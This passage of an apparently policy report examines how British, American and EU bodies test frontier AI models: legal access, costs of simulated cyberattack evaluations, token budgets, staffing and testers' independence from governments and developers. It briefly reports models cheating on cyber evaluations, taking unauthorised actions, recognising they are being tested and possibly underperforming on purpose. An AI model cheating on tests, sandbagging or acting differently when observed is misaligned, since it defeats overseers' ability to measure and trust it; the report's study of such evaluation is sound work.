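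Ministers introduced their clause at the last stage when Parliament could easily make substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models. Even if the clause becomes law, officials won't know what they can demand until they have the detailed rules.

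### Secrets, delays and foreign companies

Developers have good reason to protect their secrets, since a thief could get the results of expensive training almost for free. But the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe are weak evidence against giving government testers access. DeepSeek allegedly used ordinary access, and the accused Google employee was an insider. The LLaMA leak is the most relevant, because Meta had approved the people who received the model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that not all their examples concern outside evaluation and that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

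Much of the risk is also avoidable. Testers can work in a closed environment that stops them exporting the weights, with accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues stress such routine measures because stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make almost every other risk worse. In August 2025, for instance, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that connected to the business software Salesforce, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. Governments can add security-cleared staff and classified facilities, but an institute that knew the secrets of several competing developers would be an attractive target for spies.

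Some of the proposed protections would make the tests less independent. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions and having the developer check patterns in the queries. That might expose a thief, but it would also show the developer which dangers the testers were looking for and let it prepare for the next round. One compromise would be to keep the logs sealed unless someone suspected a breach. Another would be for the government to run the most sensitive tests on its own secure computers, but the developer would then have to trust the government with a copy of the model.

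Delay is a more immediate drawback for the public. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures do not show how much delay a duty to allow testing would cause. Britain had no such duty, so its 7 per cent must have other causes. The Commission's enforcement powers are probably too recent to explain much of the EU's figure.

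The best argument against delay is that defenders need the new models too. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. If a testing rule kept such models out of Britain for two months, attackers elsewhere might find some of those weaknesses first. But a duty to provide access doesn't have to delay a launch, because government staff can test a model while the developer completes its own checks. The US presidential order of June 2026 limits its voluntary review to 30 days. A law that made developers wait for the government's verdict with no time limit would do much more harm.

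The leading developers are American, which makes them harder for Britain to deal with. Parliament can make access to British customers conditional on cooperation, but a developer might decide that the British market is not worth the conditions and launch elsewhere. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is larger and it can base fines on worldwide turnover. The AI Act also requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials a local contact.

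A statutory right of access would help AISI if a company were reluctant, but not much if the US government objected. In September a request from the White House was apparently enough to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The US government can also use export controls, which are legally binding, as it did in June. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and American law forbade it, Anthropic would almost certainly obey American law, because it is based in the US.

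To secure early access to models, Britain needs an agreement with Washington that is harder to suspend. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to develop tests for AI models together, as Jackson reported, but this did not prevent the dispute in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI also do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping British companies become trusted private testers and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This work would be useful if access were interrupted again, but ministers could not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

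The United States does not face the same obstacle, because most of the leading developers are within its jurisdiction. In October a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which could give officials more records. The Commerce Department's testing centre still relies on voluntary agreements for access to the models themselves. Congress could replace these agreements with a legal right of access, and no foreign government could stop it.

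## The people, computing power and time that AI testing needs

A legal right to examine every unreleased model would be of limited use to CAISSI if it could not afford to examine them. Its whole budget, including salaries and computing, is $10 million a year. Whether that is enough depends on how many people and how much computing power and time it takes to produce a finding. AISI has published enough about one of its tests to give a fair idea.

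### One simulated attack from start to finish

The test is a simulated break-in called "The Last Ones". AISI's experts built an imitation company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and planted weaknesses that an attacker could exploit one after another. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest without human help. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, by the estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

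Testers measure a model's computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

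The computing was cheap. At advertised prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten cost about $850. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. Most of the expense was probably the time of experts, who had to design the network, plant the weaknesses and make sure the attack was possible.

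With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least 3 successes about a quarter of the time, so the apparent doubling from 3 successes to 6 could be chance. To have a good chance of telling a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each version. At Opus prices, that would cost $3,400 per version, still a small sum. Counting completed steps also helps, because testers learn more from an attempt that fails at step 30 than from one that fails at step 5.

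Testers also have to find out what happened in each attempt. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which staff analysed 6,390 test records. Many such records run to dozens of pages, and one person reading them all at ten minutes each would need more than six months. AISI has released software that helps sort the records, but testers cannot rely on the final score alone. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

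The finding is fairly narrow because the simulated network had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. To find out, AISI has to build networks with active monitoring and people or software that respond to an attack. It would have needed harder tests anyway, because models had completed both of its simulated networks by May 2026. The newer Mythos Preview also finished the other network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Building tests is therefore a continuing expense that grows as models improve.

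### How a small computing budget hides what a model can do

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In July 2026 AISI warned that this can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack in The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, as it did with many earlier attempts, it would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

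The warning drew on an experiment with six Anthropic and OpenAI models and five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. A model that was running out of space in its context window could summarise its earlier work and continue. The table shows the average gain when the token limit rose from the highest that published evaluations typically use to the one in the experiment.

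| Tasks | Typical limit, tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
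| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are large but vary widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because some published evaluations already allow generous limits. AISI puts the improvement at about 25 per cent when starting from 1 million tokens. In medical conversations, extra tokens hardly helped. AISI thinks they help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out a break-in.

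Cyberattacks fit that description, and the effect there is large. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long they take a human expert. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raises that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. A minister who saw only the first figure might reasonably worry too little about a model. The second figure is less certain, though. In May the longest task in this set took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is probably an extrapolation.

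A generous test can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the model's answers was right, and in half of the attempts they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out whether an attack has worked. It may be less realistic for hard chemistry questions, because the person asking may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

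AISI's remedy is to report results at several budgets. Low-budget results indicate what an amateur could do with the model, and high-budget results indicate what a well-funded group could do. But testing at high budgets gets expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate in its cyber tests rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total.

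Longer tasks will make testing more expensive. AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to need billions of tokens. At Opus prices, 1 billion tokens cost about $850. Testing a single model on 100 such tasks, with five attempts at each and 1 billion tokens per attempt, would cost about $425,000.

### What the institutes have to spend

| | Money per year | Staff | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|
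| AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then a planned £60 million | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | First call on public computers worth over £1.5 billion; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | $10 million | Less than a third of AISI's | Experts from other agencies |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists | Power to appoint outside experts to test models |

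The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but the spending plans of its parent department, DSIT, show £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27, or £240 million in total. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million alongside the annual budget, and a reader could easily mistake the two for separate sums.

The £1.5 billion is the value of a national computing programme that AISI shares with other researchers. The programme is of limited use for testing because unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI run on the developers' own computers. AISI can use the public machines for research and for models that anyone can download.

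The £120 million was part of the British Budget of 28 October. It will support AISI's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, but neither that report nor AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the number of years it covers. The money would raise AISI's planned budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

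The American centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A bill before Congress, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would double the centre's funding. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know what the centre would need.

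Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, reported that the computing for all attempts on one set of mathematics problems cost over $220,000. If CAISSI spent its entire $10 million on such exercises, it could run about 45. If it instead employed 20 testers at $300,000 each, including their offices and equipment, the remaining $4 million would pay for 18 exercises a year. CAISSI has to cover hacking and weapons, as well as several developers.

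Money seems to affect results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is only suggestive, because the American staff may have reported weaknesses that the developers kept secret. Transformer also says that the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, so a lack of talent is an unlikely explanation.

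The EU AI Office is the hardest to compare. Its total staff is not comparable to AISI's 100 technical specialists because the office writes guidance and enforces the AI Act as well as evaluating models.

### Recruiting testers and keeping them

The people who can test frontier models could earn more by building them. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that this makes it hard for the government to hire them. He wants people to serve "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry or research.

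AISI also pays less than the private sector, but it has recruited well. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Special hiring rules have helped AISI recruit. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, normally requires open competition but allows exceptions, such as for temporary posts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link AISI's success in recruiting to the commission's support for urgent and specialist hiring. Such exceptions save months, which matters because a developer may release several models in a year. The work itself probably attracts staff too, since few jobs outside the companies let people study unreleased models. If so, staff may soon start to leave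 an institute that loses early access.

Short stays bring in people who know how companies currently train their models, but they are expensive. A tester who stays for two years and takes six months to learn the institute's methods spends a quarter of her paid time learning. Her successor may also struggle to repeat her tests if she did not write down how she ran them. Each departure affects a small centre more. CAISSI has lost staff and has had no permanent director since its last one resigned, according to the Associated Press. AISI reduces the disruption by keeping its tests in shared software called Inspect, so newcomers can run them without having written them.

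### How long testers get before a release

In October 2024 AISI described three levels of testing, in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Adapt tests to the model, devise new attacks, read individual results and use some experts | One to two weeks |
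| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes compare people working with and without it | Several weeks |

AISI meant each level of testing to trigger the next if it found something worrying. The plan's weakness is that automated tests can miss a danger, and AISI rated their accuracy as low. A report that testers found nothing alarming is therefore worth much more after a month of expert work than after three days of automated tests, and a minister should ask which kind of testing the report is based on.

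Developers have sometimes allowed less than a week for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. AISI got no time with Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The 30 days in the American order of June 2026 would be enough for the first two levels and perhaps for a hurried version of the third.

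An institute can prepare for a short deadline, as AISI does by designing and reviewing its experiments and drafting the form of its report before it receives a model. Staff can then start at once. With more computers, an institute can run ten attempts at The Last Ones side by side, but it cannot split a single attempt among them, because each step of the attack depends on the one before. The larger token budgets that AISI now recommends therefore make individual attempts longer as well as more expensive.

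AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of the model, which a developer could supply sooner. But the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower and the second completed it, so a report based only on the first would have been out of date almost immediately. A sensible arrangement would be to run the slow tests on the early version and repeat the quick ones on the final version.

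### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may do worse than it could at a dangerous task, or follow rules it would break elsewhere. Testers try to prevent this by making tests look like ordinary work, but that is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a closed test environment. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

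That experiment showed that an agent could find out where it was, but not that it would change its behaviour as a result. The possibility that it would is one more reason to distrust reassuring results, since a model may have failed a task or behaved well only because it recognised the test. The doubt is greatest when testers want to know how a model would act unobserved, because any test involves observing it.

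Realistic test environments take longer to build, and testers need to vary them so that models do not learn to recognise them. Testers may also have to look for signs that a model is failing deliberately. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting this.

### A few strong institutes or one in every country

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI. Concentrating the testing would save money, because most of the cost of a test lies in building it. Once a simulated network exists, another attempt costs any government $85 or less. If eleven countries split AISI's planned £60 million equally, each would have about £5.5 million, which is less than the American centre gets. They would also compete for the same few specialists. Developers would have to explain every new model eleven times, and their secrets could be stolen from any of eleven places.

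Governments already share some of the work. Several national institutes, including the American centre, use AISI's Inspect software. In July 2026 AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul to agree on good practice.

Sharing has limits, however. A country without its own testers depends on what a foreign institute is willing and permitted to tell it, so it relies on another government for information instead of on the developer. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, so even with generous funding it might be of little use to anyone else. Britain learned in September 2026 how quickly a friendly government can interrupt access to models. Also, if every institute runs the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers, and their agreement will look more convincing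 than it should.

The best compromise is probably a handful of institutes, under different governments, that can build tests and check each other's results, plus small teams of experts in other countries. A small team could not have built The Last Ones, but it could run a shared copy. It could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and could afford to at $1.19 an attempt. It could also test released models in its own language, and tell its own ministers how many attempts, tokens and days a foreign institute used to reach a finding.

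## Independence of AI testers from government and from developers

The US testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. None of this required a change in the law, because the centre has no statute of its own and is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the President. Testers also depend on developers, who control access to unreleased models and have trained many of the people able to test them.

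### The American centre in 2026

In April Collin Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, took charge of the centre, then called CAISI, and held the post for four days. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration at the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department announced Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, as the next director, and a spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" to The Daily Signal.

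In May the department took down a notice on its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the instruction to stop publishing on 9 June, in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to halt its public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre could still test models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that the whole administration was working closely together. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser to let the centre publish its research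 "to the extent possible".

The centre continued to publish some research at first. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model the centre finished testing on 8 July, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Later that month, the centre and the British institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because publishing their weaknesses does not harm American developers. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

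Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent institute, NIST, also became the centre's acting director. The department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for an explanation of both directors' departures, the missing notice and the block on reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them.

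The centre got its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

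| Event | What is documented | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's departure, April | He left after four days, and the department announced a successor | Unnamed sources say the White House asked him to resign, and some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic |
| Missing notice, May | The department's website no longer showed it | Unnamed sources say White House officials ordered its removal |
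| Halt to publication, June | The centre published at least two assessments of Chinese models in July | The instruction itself, which rests on unnamed sources |
| Fall's departure, July | He confirmed that he had resigned | Khanna cites press reports that the White House forced him out |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn | The centre has only an acting director, who also runs NIST | The request, which rests on two unnamed former officials |

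The unconfirmed reports are consistent with one another, but several could come from the same few people in a dispute over who should control AI testing. The Journal's sources described such a dispute, in which some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. Even so, the documented events show that the centre has little protection. Its director has no fixed term, and the centre apparently has no legal duty to publish.

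Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to increase the centre's funding, H.R. 9363, would also establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, FedScoop reports. If the bill became law, closing the centre would require an act of Congress, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably could not stop the President from dismissing the centre's director.

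### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
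2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

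The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. The government could therefore see a model fairly early, but developers can skip the whole process.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only through NIST's director, whom the other agencies must consult. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Much of the technical work will therefore probably fall to the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

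The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Before the order, the centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about tests.

Officials keep the framework for these reviews secret, and CBS News reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", but people outside it cannot tell what he meant.

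Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its limits on access to advanced models, including the June export controls. They asked for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking about the White House's AI framework two months later.

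#### The NSA director's two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Because the threshold and the results are secret, outside experts could not catch a mistake, such as a threshold set so high that a dangerous model might escape review.

The criticism slightly overstates his power, because three agencies share responsibility for developing the tests and he must consult others before deciding. But all of them work for the President, and consulting them does not oblige him to change his mind. Budd reads the order as also letting him decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

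The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The expert assessors would be independent of developers but less independent of government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors who check the head of one of its own agencies, and a centre that relies on the department's contracts has some reason to soften its criticism.

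#### The case for secrecy and central control

The administration has published little in defence of these arrangements, but there is a reasonable case for them. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. The NSA also knows much about foreign hackers that it cannot share with a civilian centre's readers. Budd, who wanted the centre to keep publishing, called the NSA's expertise "critical".

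That justifies keeping attack methods secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece against the framework, agrees but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. An attacker would probably benefit even less from learning that a review had taken place. Congress has long handled classified reports, so agencies can keep information from the public and still share it with the committees that oversee them.

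The argument for central control is that one office can settle disagreements between agencies and spare developers several sets of demands, and that an elected President is a more legitimate judge of national risk than a technical centre. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

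But the White House also wants American companies to win a race with China, so it has a reason to play down findings that would slow them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has warned that overzealous testing could slow them. Yet the administration has also been strict with a developer, imposing export controls on Anthropic's models. If the White House controls the tests and hides the results, nobody can easily tell whether it has restricted a company's model because of what testers found or because the company has annoyed the President. That doubt is bad for Anthropic, and it is also bad for the government if it has found a real danger and wants people to believe it.

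### AISI inside a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute is in much the same legal position as the American centre. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties or gives it a right to publish. The Secretary of State can change the institute's priorities, and ministers could merge it with another body or close it without new legislation. They changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, also without legislation.

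Individual staff have more protection than the institute does. British ministers do not normally hire or dismiss civil servants themselves, and the Civil Service Code requires officials to give honest and impartial advice. A minister would probably find it harder to remove a director within days, as the White House did. But the department could still remove a specialist on a temporary contract by letting the contract expire.

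The department has the final say over what AISI publishes, so ultimately ministers decide. In practice the institute publishes a lot, including findings unfavourable to developers, such as the unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its July tests. No case of a minister suppressing an AISI finding appears to have become public, but a suppressed finding would leave few traces. Parliament heard about the institute's November letter on the pace of AI because the Prime Minister chose to mention it. Members of Parliament can question AISI's staff in committee, but under long-standing government guidance civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so a member who suspects that a minister's account is too optimistic may not hear the testers' own view.

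When ministers are overseeing developers, AISI works for the overseer, and ministers can properly decide what it studies. Its dependence on ministers matters more when Parliament is overseeing them, because AISI then belongs to the party being overseen. A minister who had courted investment from a developer might prefer not to publicise poor test results for its model, and Parliament has no AI testers of its own to ask.

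A short statute could deal with this without removing ministers' control over priorities. For example, it could require AISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time and give a parliamentary committee a confidential copy. Ministers could withhold details from publication only for stated reasons. British law does something similar for budget forecasts by giving the Office for Budget Responsibility discretion over how it does its work. A duty to publish could make developers warier of volunteering their models, though, so it would work best alongside a legal right of access.

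### Testers' ties to developers

Burns came to the American centre from Anthropic. After leaving government, the centre's first director joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic hired several other former Biden officials and that this may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology advisers. AISI's chief technology officer likewise came from a developer, OpenAI.

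Straight Arrow News says that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. That could mean a political grudge or a conflict of interest, which would be a legitimate concern. Officials usually recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer. But there are so few frontier developers that a director who could not deal with Anthropic would miss a large part of the centre's work, and even a finding about OpenAI's models could affect Anthropic, its main competitor. Replacing him may therefore have been defensible in principle, but if a conflict of interest was the reason, officials should have noticed it before he started, because his previous employer was publicly known.

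Conflicts of interest from testers' future jobs are harder to manage than those from their past jobs. The short "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios wants would make moves to industry routine. If a centre had 20 testers on two-year tours, about ten would need a new job within the next 12 months at any given time. The best-paid offers would probably come from the companies whose models they were testing. Even an honest tester might then choose, from two reasonable ways to describe a finding, the one less awkward for the company.

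Existing rules limit some conflicts of interest. US criminal law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so a tester who still owns shares in a developer must normally sell them or avoid working on its models. British civil servants may need permission to take certain jobs for a year or two after they leave. Neither rule does much about a tester who hopes to work for a developer later.

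#### Goodwill and gifts

Testers who need a developer's consent for access also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, so they are more tempted to stay silent, as the theory of collusion predicts. The relationship can become friendly enough for the developer to help its testers politically. In June OpenAI asked for the American centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving it.

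OpenAI may well have wanted competent testers whose approval would reassure customers. It may also have preferred a civilian centre that cannot block a launch, rather than security officials who might try to delay one. Both motives are compatible with good testing. But a centre with a small budget and few powerful allies will value OpenAI's support, and may hesitate to publish anything that would lose it.

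Some public bodies also receive donated goods or services. Companies have pledged such contributions to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, for which the government has announced £100 million. Computing time, equipment or specialist staff from companies could let the lab do more than public money alone would pay for. These donations pose less risk to the lab's independence if it could pay for replacements from its own budget. The risk is greater when a developer provides something only it can supply, such as early access to a model, because the lab might have to abandon a study if the developer withdrew that access.

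The lab could reduce the risk by publishing what each company gives and getting multi-year commitments. It could also avoid using a developer's gifts in tests of that developer's models. These steps would cost little and would let outsiders judge whether a favourable finding came from a study that depended on the company's help.

#### Expertise has to come from somewhere

A government cannot test frontier models without people who understand them, and many of those people learned their skills at developers. A former employee may know which safety tests a company tends to rush, or recognise that an impressive set of results omits the difficult cases. A strict ban on hiring former developer employees would make a testing institute look more independent, but the institute would be less able to question what developers told it and still dependent on them for information.

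This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against limits, because an institute does not need every tester to have the same background. Universities train machine-learning researchers, and security firms and intelligence agencies employ people who know how to break into networks. A mixed team is also less likely to share one set of assumptions. An institute could let former employees design tests for their old company's models but give someone with no connection to the company the final say on the report.

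### Evaluators whom developers hire or invite in

Developers also choose their own outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the White House accord later that month, six companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended.

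Government testers usually see a model only shortly before release. Evaluators embedded in the company could watch training, check how staff use unreleased models, and hear about a worrying result on the day it appears. If the companies are generous in keeping their promises, these evaluators may learn more about decisions on training and internal use than AISI or CAISI can now.

Private evaluators will not have the independence of government staff unless someone other than the developer controls their work. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluation firm with two or three large clients could lose much of its income if it offended one of them, and a confidentiality clause could stop it from explaining why the work had ended. A government tester's salary does not depend on any particular developer, though the institute's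 access may.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose, and help fund them through an industry fee. The memo exaggerates when it says that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by companies or evaluators they select, because AISI and the American centre test models too. But it makes a useful comparison with accounting, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the outside auditors of public companies. An auditor that fears losing its accreditation has a reason to report findings its client dislikes, and AI evaluators now mostly lack that reason. The proposed fee would be opt-in, however, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor might be able to leave the scheme.

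| Arrangement | Who directs the evaluators | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's tests | The Commerce Department, and reportedly the White House informally | The developer, by withholding models; the administration; or Congress, by cutting off money |
| Reviews under Executive Order 14409 | The Treasury, NSA and CISA | The developer, by not taking part; or the President, by revoking the order |
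| AISI's tests | Ministers, through their department | The developer, by withholding models; or ministers |
| Evaluators whom a developer hires or embeds | The evaluators' employer, within limits the developer sets | The developer, subject to any contract |
| The proposed clearinghouse | Accredited firms under federal oversight | Congress, if it sets up the clearinghouse by law; and perhaps a developer that opts out |

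A developer can end any existing testing arrangement, at least for its own unreleased models. Hired evaluators are in the weakest position because the developer can take away their income as well as their access. Political leaders can also stop government testers' work, even when the developer is willing to continue.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are hiring their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that somebody has to check those evaluators. Government staff could repeat a sample of their tests, question them without the developer present, and find out which access requests the developer refused. Developers would have to release evaluators from confidentiality when they talk to government testers, and promise to tell the government before ending an evaluator's contract. Evaluators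 could still lose the contract after an unfavorable report, but officials would know and could ask to see the report.

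## How test findings reach decisions about frontier AI

A test finding can change what happens to a model only if it reaches someone with power over that model, early enough and in a form that person can act on. In 2026 AISI's findings reached the Prime Minister, and earlier ones had led developers to fix particular faults. Evidence that AISI's findings affected larger decisions, such as whether to train or release a model, is much harder to find.

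### The letter to the Prime Minister

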